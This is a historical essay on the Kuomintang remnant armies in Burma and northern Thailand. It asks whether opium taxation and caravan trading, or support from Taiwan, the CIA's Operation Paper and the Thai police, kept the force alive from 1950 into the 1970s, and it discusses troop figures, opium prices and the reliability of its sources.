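# The Kuomintang Remnant Armies in Burma and the Opium Economy

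## How the army came to be stranded

The remnant army was a force of Chinese Nationalist soldiers who crossed into Burma from Yunnan, in China's far south-west, around the turn of 1950 and stayed in the borderlands of Burma, Laos and Thailand for decades. They served the Kuomintang (KMT), the party that had ruled mainland China and lost the civil war to the Communists in 1949. Its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had moved his government to Taiwan, which documents of the time call Formosa, and southern China lay between him and these troops. They arrived hungry and short of ammunition, and the Burmese government wanted them gone. Three years later they numbered about 12,000, held much of the land east of the Salween River and dealt in opium.

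### The crossing

Lu Han, the chairman of Yunnan province, went over to the Communists in December 1949, and their People's Liberation Army (PLA) attacked the Nationalist units that had not followed him. Cui (2022), in *KMT Troops and the Border Consolidation Process in Northern Thailand*, dates the end of resistance inside the province to 24 February 1950. By then Li Kuo-hui, a regimental commander in the Eighth Army, had led out more than 2,000 men, and about 2,500 more had escaped from the 93rd Division of the 26th Army.

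Those figures are higher than official figures from the time. In the United Nations' *Complaint by the Union of Burma Regarding Aggression Against Her* (1953), Burma's foreign minister wrote that some 1,700 men had entered Kengtung, the easternmost of the Shan States, early in 1950. About a thousand more had crossed into Indochina, where the French disarmed and interned them, which may explain part of the difference.

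The army became associated with the name of General Li Mi, a native of Yunnan and the commander of the Eighth Army. Strong (1950), in *The Chargé in China (Strong) to the Secretary of State*, reported from Taipei in August that Li Mi was communicating from Hong Kong and Bangkok, and that he had threatened to resign if ordered to talk the troops into surrender. Popular accounts, such as Lost Footsteps' *KMT Invasion of 1950*, nevertheless say he led the retreat. Li Kuo-hui was in charge on the ground, while Li Mi's early work seems to have been mostly fundraising. TIME's *Burma* describes him going to Bangkok to ask rich Chinese merchants for arms and supplies.

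### The Shan States in 1950

The troops had walked into a highland region of small principalities bordering China, Laos and Thailand, ruled by hereditary princes called sawbwas. The British had governed the lowlands of Burma directly and the hills through these princes. The constitution of 1947 left the princes in charge of administration and police and gave their states a right to secede after ten years. Burma became independent in 1948, and within a year its government was at war with Communist rebels, with the Karen (a large ethnic minority in the south-east) and with mutineers from its own army and police. It had few soldiers to spare for a remote frontier that it had never really administered. Before the Nationalist soldiers arrived, hill farmers already grew opium poppies and bartered the raw opium, the dried sap of the plant, for goods they could not make. The trade was an ordinary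 part of the local economy, with customers among the local Chinese, in Yunnan and across South-East Asia.

### From Tachilek to Mong Hsat

The troops first settled around Tachilek, a small town in Kengtung on the Thai border. In June 1950 the Burmese government told them to surrender or leave. Their field commander refused and said his men would fight back if attacked.

Burma attacked anyway. In a telegram of 28 July, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in China* (1950), Secretary of State Dean Acheson reported that about 1,000 Burmese soldiers were fighting some 2,200 Nationalists. Taiwan's foreign minister, Yeh, complained to Strong of six ground attacks and of six British aircraft called in from Singapore. Acheson wanted Taiwan to order the Nationalist troops to lay down their arms. He argued that their presence helped the Communists by drawing Burmese battalions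 to Kengtung and away from the fight against Burma's own Communist rebels.

The remnant army probably began moving from Tachilek to Mong Hsat, a town further west, in July 1950 and arrived some months later. The usual account dates both the Burmese capture of Tachilek and the army's move to Mong Hsat to July. But Acheson wrote at the end of that month that the Nationalists were holding off the attempt to disarm them, and Burma later dated the decisive engagements only to the second half of the year. The CIA's *Chinese Nationalist Troops in Kengtung* (1950), a report of 1 November, placed the force in a camp about ten kilometres from Mae Sai, the Thai town across the river from Tachilek, which it had only recently left.

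Burma may not have pushed the army very hard. Shan News' *The Secret Army* quotes a history of the army by Richard Gibson and Wenhua Chen, which describes a possible deal with Ne Win, the Burmese army's commander. According to Li Kuo-hui and other veteran officers, Ne Win let them go to a remote part of Kengtung so long as they stayed out of sight and did not draw Peking's attention. He could then claim a victory and turn back to his other enemies. Gibson and Chen admit that the record is unclear, and the officers had reason to deny that they lost the town in battle. But a deal would explain why a beaten force kept its weapons and had time to settle.

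Mong Hsat suited the troops well. The town sits in a basin ringed by hills, with about sixty square miles of rice land, and is close enough to Thailand to receive supplies from there. It also had a wartime airstrip, which they repaired and lengthened. The Burmese army tried several times over the next two years to drive them out and failed.

### How many men

From this base the army grew fast, although estimates of how fast differ. One set of figures rises from about 1,500 men in March 1950 to over 4,000 in April 1951 and 6,000 at the end of that year, then roughly doubles in 1952. Other counts are much higher. The CIA's *Chinese Communist and Nationalist Troop Disposition, Yunnan-Burma Border* (1951) put the army at slightly more than 10,000 men in September 1951.

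| Date | Estimated strength | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1950 | 1,700 entering Kengtung | Burma's complaint to the United Nations |
| July 1950 | 2,200 | U.S. State Department |
| November 1950 | about 2,700 | CIA |
| End of 1950 | about 10,000 | Cui |
| September 1951 | slightly over 10,000 | CIA |
| March 1953 | 12,000 | Burma's complaint to the United Nations |
| 1953 | 30,000 to 40,000 | Cui |

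Much of the disagreement is probably about who counted as a soldier. The CIA's figure for November 1950 covers only the men under one general near Mae Sai. The larger totals may include refugees from Yunnan, scattered bands in the hills and guerrillas still inside China. TIME's *The Allies*, for instance, gave Li Mi some 30,000 men but described them as a guerrilla army fighting on the Chinese mainland. For early 1953, 12,000 seems the most reliable figure. Burma was accusing Taiwan of aggression before the United Nations and had good reason to make the invading army sound large, so its ministers are unlikely to have left out 20,000 men.

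The army's exact size is uncertain, but most of its growth came from the region itself. Stragglers and refugees kept crossing from Yunnan, and the army sent agents to recruit in Kokang and the Wa States, two districts on the Chinese border. It also forced Shan, Wa and Lahu villagers into its ranks. By 1953 a large share of its soldiers had been born in the hills where they were stationed or just across the border.

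According to Foley, the army had also set up a de facto administration that levied its own taxes and took recruits and supplies from the villages. He writes that the army tied down so many Burmese troops that by the spring of 1953 the government could hardly mount a serious operation against anyone else.

### What came after

Li Mi's troops invaded Yunnan in May 1951 and tried again in 1952, but the PLA drove them back each time. After Burma complained to the United Nations, Taiwan withdrew 6,568 of them between November 1953 and June 1954, by Cui's count, and about 5,000 stayed behind. Chinese and Burmese forces broke up the remaining bases in the winter of 1960–61, and Taiwan withdrew another 3,371 soldiers that spring. The Third Army under Li Wen-huan and the Fifth Army under Tuan Shi-wen refused to go and moved into northern Thailand with some 1,400 and 1,800 men respectively.

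### What a metropole supplies

Armies far from home usually depend on a metropole, the home state that sends a distant force what it cannot get where it is. To ask whether opium took the place of the state that this army had lost, one first has to be definite about what such a state provides. It comes under five heads:

1. Money: pay for the troops, and cash for whatever they have to buy locally.
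2. Weapons and equipment: arms, ammunition, radios and clothing, along with the means of delivering them.
3. People: replacements for the dead and the deserters, and trained officers and specialists, who are harder to find than riflemen.
4. Refuge and diplomatic cover: ground where the enemy will not follow, and a government that speaks for the force abroad.
5. Orders and purpose: a chain of command that can appoint, dismiss and recall, and a reason for the men to go on fighting.

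Money, ammunition and political recognition are separate things, and an army can have plenty of one and none of another. A rich army may still find nobody willing to sell it ammunition. Cash from a sympathetic merchant can buy rice, but it cannot get a general recognised as the governor of a province.

In most of these respects, the army had almost no outside support in 1950. The CIA found that the army bought its food from merchants who brought it in from Thailand, paying partly with "a small sum of money" from the Nationalist embassy in Bangkok. Li Kuo-hui had earlier borrowed from the regent of Kengtung, who also took part in the officers' opium deals, but this ended when the two sides quarrelled over those deals. In August Li asked a contact in Bangkok to find him five million baht for clothing and supplies, and offered to fight the Viet Minh, the Communist-led rebels in Indochina. The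 contact could not raise the money and told him to drop the plan.

Yeh told Strong that he had tried to buy ammunition from Thailand with American dollars, but the Thai government had refused after considering the request for ten days. The French had first seemed willing to let the troops into Laos, then changed their minds. The only ammunition the army got came from Burmese rebels, who wanted its help attacking the port of Moulmein.

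Whether Taiwan controlled the troops is the hardest question to judge. When Strong remarked that it did not, Yeh agreed. But this answer was useful to Yeh, who had just said that if Burma went to the United Nations, his government could reply that the troops had refused to obey orders. A government may disown its soldiers in public for diplomatic cover while still giving them orders.

Evidence from the next two years points to a much closer tie with Taiwan. Burma gave the United Nations papers captured from the army, which Ba Maung (1953) submitted for publication in *Complaint by the Union of Burma Regarding Aggression Against It*. In a message of January 1951, Chiang Kai-shek praised Li Mi and his men for holding firm when so many officers had surrendered. A letter dated 5 July, probably of 1951, mentions arms and ammunition received from Taiwan. In 1952 a regimental commander passed on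 instructions from the chief of the general staff in Taipei, and the army was sending political officers to Taiwan for training. Burma supplied the translations and was trying to prove that Taiwan ran the army, so the selection is not neutral. Even so, the papers show that a chain of command was in use and that the men could still see the recovery of China as their own cause.

The same papers show that the support was patchy. In November 1952 one officer wrote that his unit's funds had not arrived and that it would have to provide for itself. Under the plan of action enclosed with his letter, the men were to get supplies locally, without angering the villagers if possible, and to rob the government's treasury and stores if there was a fight.

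By then, other governments were also involved. Under Operation Paper, a covert programme approved in late 1950, the United States had armed the force for attacks on Yunnan. In February 1952, in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Legation at Saigon* (1952), Acheson told American missions to treat reports of American help as "entirely without foundation in fact", although the reports were true. So the army had lost its home state's territory but still received some of the services a state provides, including some from foreign governments.

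There are two main competing explanations for how the army lasted. The first is that taxes on opium and the caravans that carried it replaced the support of the lost state, giving the army its own income and freeing it from any paymaster. The second is that foreign governments kept the army alive, with Taiwan, the United States and Thailand supplying weapons, protection and refuge that opium money alone could not have bought.

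## The case that opium replaced the lost state

General Tuan Shi-wen, who commanded the Fifth Army, gave the best-known version of the first explanation. In 1967 he told a British journalist that his men had to keep fighting Communism, that an army needed money for guns, and that "in these mountains the only money is opium."

The historian Alfred McCoy quoted the remark in his 1972 book *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia*. Fifty years later, Cui still listed McCoy's work among the few outstanding studies of the army's part in the drug trade. McCoy argued that once Taiwan stopped paying the Third and Fifth Armies, their generals had only opium to finance their operations. Yet by the late 1960s the two armies were moving about 90 per cent of the opium that left Burma for Thailand, and they charged other traffickers for safe passage.

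Opium could have replaced the lost state without doing everything that a state does. An army that can take its food and recruits from the villages around it needs cash only for what the villages cannot supply, mainly weapons, and opium may have earned enough to pay for those. If so, losing the state that paid it did the army fairly little harm.

### Food, men and taxes in Burma

The army could live without much money in the 1950s because it took most of what it needed. Rice land surrounded its headquarters at Mong Hsat. After the failed invasion of Yunnan in 1952, its units spread from the Chinese border across the territory east of the Salween, drove out the Burmese officials, and became the only effective government for perhaps a million people.

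*The Rise of the Bo* (Buchanan 2017), a dissertation on the strongmen of Shan State, cites a CIA report of December 1953 on how the Nationalist army collected rice. According to the report, officers in the Wa States and around Mong Hsat called village headmen together and ordered them to collect rice in return for receipts. The army promised to pay the holders of these receipts once it had defeated the Communists in China. It never did, so the collections amounted to a tax. Some of the army's buyers paid cash, but well below the market price. Elaine Lewis, an American missionary who lived in Kengtung at the time, wrote in 1957 that the areas where the Nationalists operated were getting poorer and poorer and that some villages were having to flee.

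Recruits cost as little as rice because the army conscripted villagers. By the time of the CIA's *Opium Production and Movement in Southeast Asia* (1971), a secret report on the regional trade, local men made up most of the force. However, the villages could not supply trained officers.

Opium was the one thing the villages produced that the army could sell abroad for a good price. Officers told their units to tax the villages near their positions in opium. Adrian Cowell, a documentary film-maker who first visited Shan State in 1958, described quotas that villages had to fill "under pain of death, usually that of the luckless headman". Lewis reported that when a village fell short, soldiers sometimes executed the headman or burned the houses. Villagers who had not grown enough had to get opium from someone else to pay the tax, so growers elsewhere gained a second set of customers.

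Buchanan notes that this violence lost the army the support of the population. He argues more broadly that neither force nor opium money explains how strongmen kept control in Shan State, and that the successful ones gave villagers something they needed, above all protection from the Burmese army and other armed bands. The remnant army taxed and conscripted people as a government would, but it seems to have given them very little in return.

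Still, the tax raised money. Cowell thought that by 1958 the trade was lucrative enough to pay the soldiers and leave high profits for their officers. If he was right, opium could have supported the army some years before the army had to rely on it. But the soldiers collected the tax with foreign weapons. McCoy, who thought them "better opium traders than guerrillas", writes that they used American-supplied arms to force the hill tribes to grow more opium. They also depended on foreigners to get the opium out of the hills. Mule trains and aircraft brought weapons and supplies to Mong Hsat and carried opium back to Chiang Mai, the main city of northern Thailand. The usual buyers there were the Thai police under General Phao.

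The army's dealings with Karen rebels depended on the same imported rifles. In late 1951 it formed a loose alliance with the Karen National Defence Organisation, the largest of the ethnic rebel groups still fighting the Burmese government. The Karen knew the country and could get food more easily, while the army had modern weapons. In 1950 Burmese rebels had been supplying the army with ammunition, but now the army supplied arms to the rebels. Some of the American weapons reached Burma's Communist rebels, apparently through the Karen. The alliance helped to feed the army, but it is poor evidence for the power of opium money, because the army provided foreign weapons in return.

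Kokang, one of the old opium districts, is a better example. Olive Yang, the sister of its hereditary ruler, controlled the routes from its hills down to the lowlands. At nineteen she had raised a force of more than a thousand soldiers. In 1953 the Burmese government got her and the Kokang militia to drive the remnant army out of the state. She then worked with the soldiers she had expelled to traffic opium to Thailand for the rest of the decade. The Burmese authorities arrested her in 1962, but the remnant army went on using the routes for years. It had found that it could buy a district's opium without holding the district, and its later business in Shan State worked in much the same way.

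### The caravan business of the 1960s

The Third and Fifth Armies moved to mountain camps in northern Thailand after 1961, leaving behind the villages they had taxed. McCoy argues that they nevertheless became more important in the opium trade, partly because their Thai competitors were giving it up. Thailand had banned the growing and smoking of opium in 1959.

He illustrates the change with Ban Wat, a village fifteen miles from Chiang Mai that an Australian anthropologist had studied. Its merchants sold rice on credit to Hmong farmers (whom writers of the time called Meo) and returned at harvest to collect the debts and trade for opium. Twenty major traders worked from the village at the height of the boom, but by 1968 there was only one. Two merchants had gone broke when the police confiscated their opium, and another when his customers moved to another province without paying him.

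Anyone who buys an illegal crop on credit runs these risks, and an army can deal with them better than a village shopkeeper can. The generals' organisation could track a Hmong clan when it moved and make it pay its debts. They had enough guns to protect their caravans from bandits and keep the demands of the Thai police low.

The trade began with small loans from Yunnanese traders, whom the Thais called Haw. They opened permanent shops in most of the large opium villages, sold torches, tinned food, cloth, salt and shoes, and readily gave credit against the next harvest. A Thai Interior Ministry report of 1962, which McCoy quotes, found that the overwhelming majority of opium traders in the hills were Haw. They usually knew one another, even when they lived 200 kilometres apart, and most regarded Ban Yang, a village near the Third Army's headquarters, as their centre. The report also described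 their close contacts with armed bands in fortified camps along the frontier, who escorted the opium down the jungle trails. By 1965 the main Yunnanese villages in northern Thailand had about 6,600 inhabitants.

McCoy calls this credit system "a form of debt slavery". The loan terms Buchanan reports for Burma, drawn partly from a 1964 United Nations survey, suggest that this description is largely accurate. Many families east of the Salween ran out of rice for three or four months of the year and borrowed from the village shopkeeper, often at 10 to 20 per cent a month. After four months, a family would owe 40 to 80 per cent more than it had borrowed, even without compounding. Many repaid in opium, and after a bad harvest they had to plant more of it to catch up.

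Traders in the mountains paid in gold and old silver rupees from British India as well as in opium, according to the CIA. But opium was the only source of cash for thousands of hill farmers.

Inside Shan State, the armies bought much of the opium themselves. Tuan and Li Wen-huan had divided the territory along the Salween to keep their men from fighting each other, with Tuan's caravans working east of the river and Li's working west. Li had seven radio posts stretching almost 250 miles from his headquarters at Tam Ngop in Thailand to Lashio in northern Shan State. Tuan had eleven more on his side of the river.

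Between 80 and 100 soldiers guarded each post, and they also bought opium. At the start of the planting season they toured the surrounding country, paid advances to village headmen, negotiated with Shan rebels and paid local traders for options to buy their opium later. They radioed headquarters with an estimate of the size and value of the coming harvest. The commanders used these reports to work out which districts would have the most opium and where to send the mules.

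Eighteen posts of 80 to 100 men each would have held 1,440 to 1,800 soldiers, about half of the 3,200 men McCoy gives for the two armies together. He may have left some local recruits out of that total, but buying opium must still have been everyday work for a large part of the force.

The caravans mostly went north between October and March and came back between March and August, once the farmers had harvested the crop. The smallest had 100 mules and the largest as many as 600. A Shan rebel commander from the country west of Lashio put the average Third Army caravan at about 400. The escort was usually about 300 soldiers, not many for such a valuable load, but they carried mortars, heavy machine guns and recoilless rifles. They also sent scouts well ahead and could call the nearest posts for help by field radio.

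American missionaries in the hills described how villagers reacted when one of these columns came to collect opium. As soon as the villagers heard it was coming, the women and children ran into the forest and the men stayed to protect the houses. The women and children came out again after the soldiers had loaded the mules and left.

Smaller traders often joined the columns for safety and paid the army $9 for every kilogram of opium they brought. McCoy attributes this high fee to the cost of travelling alone. One Shan rebel leader estimated that a caravan needed at least 50 armed men to survive and 200 to be completely safe in normal conditions, and an M-16 rifle cost $250 to $300 in Chiang Mai in 1971.

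At $300 each, 50 rifles would cost $15,000, the same as the escort fee on about 1,700 kilograms, or 33 mule loads. A merchant with ten mules was better off paying the army, but a rebel band with fifty mules would have paid $22,500 per journey, more than the rifles cost. Such a band may have paid because fifty armed men were the minimum, or because it could not raise the money for weapons in advance.

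The two armies patrolled the Thai border for the Thai government, which gave them enough authority there to collect another "duty" of $4.50 on each kilogram of opium entering the country. In 1966–67 the CIA had them patrolling 75 miles of border. Shan rebel leaders claimed in 1971 that the armies' collectors covered the whole northern frontier from Mae Sai to Mae Hong Son. An ordinary customs service could never have watched all the narrow mountain trails, but the armies' radio posts spotted most caravans soon after they set out, and soldiers were usually waiting at the other end.

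### What one caravan was worth

By McCoy's figures, one caravan could have carried enough opium to rearm both armies. Four hundred mules carrying 50 kilograms each could bring back 20 tonnes of raw opium, worth $1.2 million at the 1967 retail price in Chiang Mai of $60 a kilogram. A rifle for each of the 3,200 men, at the 1971 price of $300, would have cost $960,000, leaving $240,000.

This makes the business look better than it was. The $1.2 million values the opium at retail prices, before the army had paid any farmers, guards or mule drivers, and the opium and rifle prices are four years apart. Buchanan cites CIA reports of prices at several points along the route, which allow an estimate of the army's margin.

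| Where the opium changed hands | Price per kg, 1955 | Price per kg, 1974 | Value of 20 tonnes, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growers in the hills | $15 | $17–18 | $340,000–360,000 |
| Kengtung | $44.10 | $35 | $700,000 |
| Thai–Burmese border | $59.20 | $56 | $1.12 million |
| Chiang Mai | $76 | $53 | $1.06 million |
| Bangkok | $106 | $101 | $2.02 million |

If the army bought opium from farmers at $17.50 a kilogram and sold it in Chiang Mai at $53, a 20-tonne load left $710,000 before other costs, enough for about 2,400 rifles. If it bought from merchants in Kengtung at $35, the margin fell to $360,000. At 1955 prices, the same load bought from farmers would have left $1.22 million. The army paid nothing for opium that its soldiers took as tax.

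These prices are only estimates. In 1974, opium supposedly cost more at the border than farther along the route in Chiang Mai, which is odd for smuggled goods. McCoy's $60 for 1967 is at least plausible, since it falls between the two Chiang Mai prices. His mule loads may be too low. The CIA put each animal's load at nearly 150 pounds (68 kilograms), which would make the same caravan worth about a third more. No one has estimated the offsetting costs of wages, mules, bribes and bad debts.

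Tolls on other people's opium were a separate source of income. On 20 tonnes, the escort fee came to $180,000 and the border duty to $90,000. The army could make more by trading, but it could collect tolls without buying opium or risking a loss if the price fell.

The armies sent out more than one caravan a year. The CIA put Burma's whole harvest at about 400 tons, and a quarter of that would fill about five caravans of this size. At 1974 prices, those caravans would leave a margin of roughly $3.5 million, or some $1,100 for each of the 3,200 men. These sums exclude earnings from the refineries that the army's operatives ran in northern Thailand, which turned raw opium into morphine base weighing about a tenth as much. Rifles last for years, so it seems clear that opium could pay for small arms, even if the true margin was less than half of this estimate.

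### Turning the money into an army

In 1950 the army could not buy ammunition in Thailand even with American dollars. By 1971, according to the CIA, rebels in the hills of Burma and northern Thailand were increasingly using opium to get arms. Most of the arms came from Lao military personnel, and some reportedly came from individuals in the Thai army or border police. Representatives of the remnant army sometimes acted as middlemen, so the army now had the connections to find weapons for others.

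Others got worse terms. McCoy describes rebels in Kengtung who were trading opium they had collected as tax for overpriced rifles from the First World War. The price of an M-16 is also not much of a guide to the cost of heavier weapons. The caravans carried mortars and recoilless rifles, which need their own ammunition, and McCoy gives no prices for either.

There is better evidence that opium replaced Taiwan's pay. Taiwan kept paying the First Independent Unit, Ma Ching-kuo's 400 intelligence men, who put spying first and treated opium as a sideline. Tuan's and Li's armies, which had lost their pay, lived on the opium trade. Taiwan later wanted to reunite all three forces under Ma, but Tuan and Li saw little reason to give up what McCoy calls their "profitable autonomy". They could hardly have held out if they had still needed Taiwan's money to feed their men. The comparison is imperfect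 because Ma's unit was much smaller and its job had always been intelligence. Ma's unit also let Tuan's men trade opium at its listening posts in exchange for help with its operations.

Tuan's own explanation is weaker. He told the journalist that necessity had driven the army to deal in opium, but its soldiers had taxed and sold the drug through much of the 1950s, when Taiwan was still supporting them. Necessity may explain why the armies came to depend on opium after 1961, but not why they started dealing in it.

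Opium seems to have paid for Tuan's army, but his claim that the money served the fight against Communism is also doubtful. By McCoy's account, Tuan spent most of his time in Chiang Mai enjoying his opium fortune, and launched an occasional raid into China to improve his image. The CIA thought that opium had long been the armies' "overriding interest". After the Burmese Communists began operating in the southern Wa States in 1969, Tuan's caravans stopped going there and his men relied on travelling merchants to bring the opium out. Cultural Survival even writes of "commercial arrangements" between the Communist Party and the Nationalist warlords.

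### How reliable the figures are

Much of the detail comes from people who spoke to McCoy around 1971. McCoy writes that he and his colleagues found some facts, people and questions off limits, and that they relied on a large group of friends willing to help. Shan rebel leaders supplied several of the most useful figures, including the size of the caravans, the number of guards each one needed and the stretch of border where the army collected duty. They used the same trails and had to deal with the army's toll collectors, so they were well placed to know what an escort cost. They were also the army's rivals, and may have exaggerated the extent of its control over the frontier.

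McCoy's informants on the American side included William Young, who told him that the CIA had hired some of the soldiers left in Laos after the evacuation of 1961. McCoy writes that the CIA had sent Young to north-west Laos in 1962 to build up its work with the hill tribes. Young therefore knew the area and its armed groups at first hand, but he may not have known what Tuan or Li earned.

The Thai government's public statements are not much help. McCoy explains that the government called the soldiers civilian refugees and claimed to have broken up their units, and that the soldiers wore civilian clothes in town to support these claims. The Interior Ministry's 1962 report is all the more valuable because its researchers described armed bands in fortified camps while the government was denying that organised units existed.

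The CIA's 1971 report is the best check on McCoy's account. The agency attributed to the armies more than 80 per cent of the opium grown in Shan State, close to McCoy's figure of 90 per cent of exports, and it also wrote that rival traffickers had to pay a heavy tax or hire an escort. The two accounts are not fully independent, since McCoy also used American official sources. But the CIA had armed these troops in the 1950s and was writing in secret, so it had little reason to exaggerate their opium business. The CIA stated that the armies' ties with Taiwan had been cut for years, whereas McCoy wrote that Taiwan was still paying Ma's unit. These claims conflict unless the CIA meant only the Third and Fifth Armies.

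Both market shares are estimates, since nobody weighed the opium that left Shan State. McCoy's witnesses could describe what the army charged and roughly how much opium it carried, but they could not know how much of the money was profit, or how much of the profit the generals spent on ammunition and how much they kept for themselves.

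## The case that foreign governments kept the army alive

Tuan left out the foreigners who had armed his men and bought their opium. Those who think foreign governments kept the army alive can accept nearly all of McCoy's account of its profits, but they argue that the profits depended on foreign help. Taiwan was sending money within weeks of the army's arrival in Burma, the United States armed it for an invasion of China in 1951, and Taiwan was still flying in supplies ten years later. On this view, the army lost its home territory in 1949 but was never without a government's support for long.

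### Taiwan's first payments

Taiwan was already paying the army a little in 1950, although Li Kuo-hui's search for money in Bangkok makes the force look abandoned. Qin Yihui, in the chronology to *The Blood and Tears of the Nationalist Army in the Golden Triangle*, lists a payment of 50,000 baht that March. In early May the force's commander, Ho Shu-chuan, returned to Taipei and told the defence ministry that his men needed 150,000 to 200,000 baht a month and could hold out only until the end of May without it. Within days the ministry granted them 100,000 baht a month, and in July it raised this to 200,000.

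The larger sum came to about 90 baht for each of the 2,200 men. At that rate, the five million baht Li Kuo-hui wanted in August would have taken more than two years to arrive. Chiang also rejected a plan from Li Mi in May because the government could not afford it, and ministry officials would let Li Mi revive his old Eighth Army only if it found its own food and pay. Ho was asking for money and may have exaggerated. If he was roughly right, though, Taiwan's payments kept the force together through its first summer.

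### Operation Paper

The Korean War brought in a richer sponsor, the United States. In April 1950 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended secret help for anti-Communist forces in South-East Asia. When Chinese troops entered Korea that autumn, the Office of Policy Coordination (OPC), a covert-action agency recently placed under the CIA's control, proposed arming Li Mi's men to invade Yunnan, so that Peking would have to keep troops in the south-west that it might otherwise have sent to Korea. The CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, objected that the plan was too risky, but President Truman approved it in November.

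*Operation Paper* (2010), by the former Canadian diplomat Peter Dale Scott, gives a detailed and very critical account of what followed. Scott sees the operation as the start of a long American practice of using drug traffickers as allies.

The planners told very few people about the operation. The American embassies in Rangoon and Bangkok learned of it only well into 1951, from the British and eventually from the Thai prime minister, Phibun. The historian Victor Kaufman, quoted in the notes to Scott's *Operation Paper*, points out that Acheson had sat in on discussions of covert operations against China but had also been trying since mid-1950 to get the troops out of Burma. Either Acheson knew and did not tell his own diplomats, or he did not have the whole story himself. Kaufman searched the Truman Library and the National Archives but found nothing showing which was true.

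Historians also disagree about when the first American weapons arrived. Daniel Fineman, whom Scott follows, thinks that deliveries began soon after the Joint Chiefs' recommendation in April 1950 and that Truman merely approved a programme already under way. Burma did complain in August that an officer from the American embassy in Bangkok had appeared in the north of the country without permission. But that summer Taiwan's foreign minister could not find anyone in Thailand to sell him ammunition, and the army was getting what little it had from Burmese rebels, so any American deliveries must have been small. *The Power of Stabilizing the State in the 1950s* (Liu and Tsou 2022), an article from Taiwan's army staff college, dates the first deliveries to February and March 1951, which fits the other evidence better.

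### From Okinawa to Mong Hsat

The supplies took a roundabout route that hid their origin. In August 1950 the CIA had secretly bought an airline, Civil Air Transport (CAT). According to the CIA's history of its air operations in Laos, CAT kept flying commercial routes while providing planes and crews for secret work. It carried American weapons from Okinawa to Thailand, where the Sea Supply Company distributed them. Paul Helliwell, a Florida lawyer who worked for the OPC, had registered the company in Miami as a front. Its general agent in Bangkok was the firm of Willis Bird, a trader who had served with American intelligence in wartime China. Li Mi went to Bangkok to discuss his needs with Bird and with Phao Siyanon, the head of the Thai police.

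In 1950 Bird and the Thai generals formed a committee to bypass the American ambassador. The embassy protested to Washington in 1951: "Why is this man Bird allowed to deal with the Police Chief?" Scott found no reply on the public record. He writes that the operation was planned in the office of Taiwan's defence attaché in Bangkok. In Qin's chronology, an attaché who seems to be the same man was handling Taiwan's payments to the troops a year earlier. American help probably added to an arrangement that Taiwan had already set up.

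The Americans also attached a condition to their support. Li Mi had met General Graves Erskine, who was touring the region for Washington, in Bangkok in September 1950. Liu and Tsou write that after three meetings Li Mi had American backing, but that his troops would have to cross into China before they could be supplied by air, since drops over Burma might break international law.

The airstrip at Mong Hsat came into regular use later than popular accounts suggest. TIME reported that large, unmarked green C-46 transports landed there before the 1951 invasion. According to Liu and Tsou, the army built up the field only after the invasion failed, and the first test landing took place on 31 March 1952. TIME may have conflated the events, or a few planes may have used the old wartime strip before the army improved it. In either case, the invasion must have depended heavily on parachute drops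 and supplies brought overland from Thailand.

After receiving weapons, the army also received cash. Liu and Tsou write that the United States paid it $75,000 a month from September 1951 until April 1952. The army then had between 10,000 and 14,000 men, so the payments came to roughly $5 to $7.50 per man each month.

That date conflicts with the official American account. In 1964 the American ambassador to Burma, Henry Byroade, admitted to Ne Win that the United States had supported the troops because of the Korean War, but insisted that all contact had ended on 17 August 1951. If Liu and Tsou are right, the monthly payments began about two weeks later. Their figures come from later Taiwanese histories, not American accounts, but Byroade had an obvious reason to choose an early date. Scott dates the end of direct American support to around the end of 1951 and says indirect support continued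 for years through the Thai police and Taiwan.

American diplomats continued to deny the charges. In January 1952, Day reported telling Burma's acting foreign minister that Thailand was certainly not supplying the army (*The Chargé in Burma (Day) to the Department of State*, 1952). The minister replied that the arms smuggling was continuing and that another 900 men had just arrived. Acheson (1952) believed that the smuggling through Thailand had stopped, but he advised against approaching the Thai or Chinese governments again, partly because it would show more concern than one would expect from an uninvolved country. In February the State Department (1952) suggested that some people repeating the charges might be sincere but misinformed.

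In August 1951 one of the army's generals wrote to the Burmese commander at Mong Ping that his own men belonged to the Kuomintang army under Chiang Kai-shek. Burma later gave the letter to the United Nations.

### The raids on Yunnan

Li Mi's troops left Mong Hsat in two columns in mid-April 1951. According to Liu and Tsou, the troops had entered southern Yunnan by 21 May, and on 24 May they took Cangyuan, Gengma, Shuangjiang and Lancang, four counties near the Burmese border, where they began to run the local governments. In late July the PLA counter-attacked in strength and drove them out.

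Scott describes a much feebler campaign. He writes that local militia quickly drove the raiders back with heavy casualties, and that none of the attempts of 1951 and 1952 got more than sixty miles into China. CIA advisers went with the troops, and some of the advisers died. The number of attempts is uncertain. McCoy counts three, while the journalist Bertil Lintner counts seven. British officials were still following the fighting in late summer 1951, and The National Archives' *KMT operations Burma Yunnan frontier* (1951), a Foreign Office file from July and August, includes a map of the army's operations. Liu and Tsou are probably right that the main campaign lasted for weeks, even if it never threatened Peking's hold on the province.

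The size of the invading force is also hard to establish. An Associated Press report in July put it at about 15,000, but two months later the CIA counted only about 10,000 in the whole army. Either the larger figure includes guerrillas already inside China or it is wrong. McCoy gives a figure of about 2,100 men for the last attempt, in August 1952.

Liu and Tsou blame the defeat on a lack of weapons, which arrived a few at a time, and above all on poor training. More than half of Li Mi's troops belonged to newly formed units that had gone into battle without any training. The plan also relied on help from the people of Yunnan. A Nationalist official later told a British diplomat that the army had expected a popular movement to grow rapidly once the troops crossed the border, but it had not.

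The raids seem to have done very little to help the Americans in Korea. If local militia did most of the fighting, as Scott writes, Peking hardly needed to divert its regular army. By the end of 1951 Truman had come to see the troops as a threat to his policy of containing Communism and wanted them out.

Liu and Tsou make a much larger claim, that the army held back Communism across mainland South-East Asia and helped Taiwan to survive. They even suggest that it kept Peking from sending its best troops to the battle of Kuningtou, on an island off the Chinese coast, but that battle took place in October 1949, before Li Kuo-hui's men had left Yunnan. Liu and Tsou say they want Taiwanese soldiers to admire the army. They are more useful on dates, flights and payments than on the army's importance.

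### Phao and the return cargo

Foreign ties also gave the army the buyer it needed for its opium. Phao was an ideal customer because Thailand's state opium monopoly, which supplied licensed smokers until 1959, needed more opium than it could legally import at a good price. His border police staged raids to seize the army's opium and handed it to the monopoly, which paid them a reward of one-eighth of the opium's retail value. Scott writes that this went on for at least seven years and helped pay for the border police, a force that American intelligence had been arming and training since 1948.

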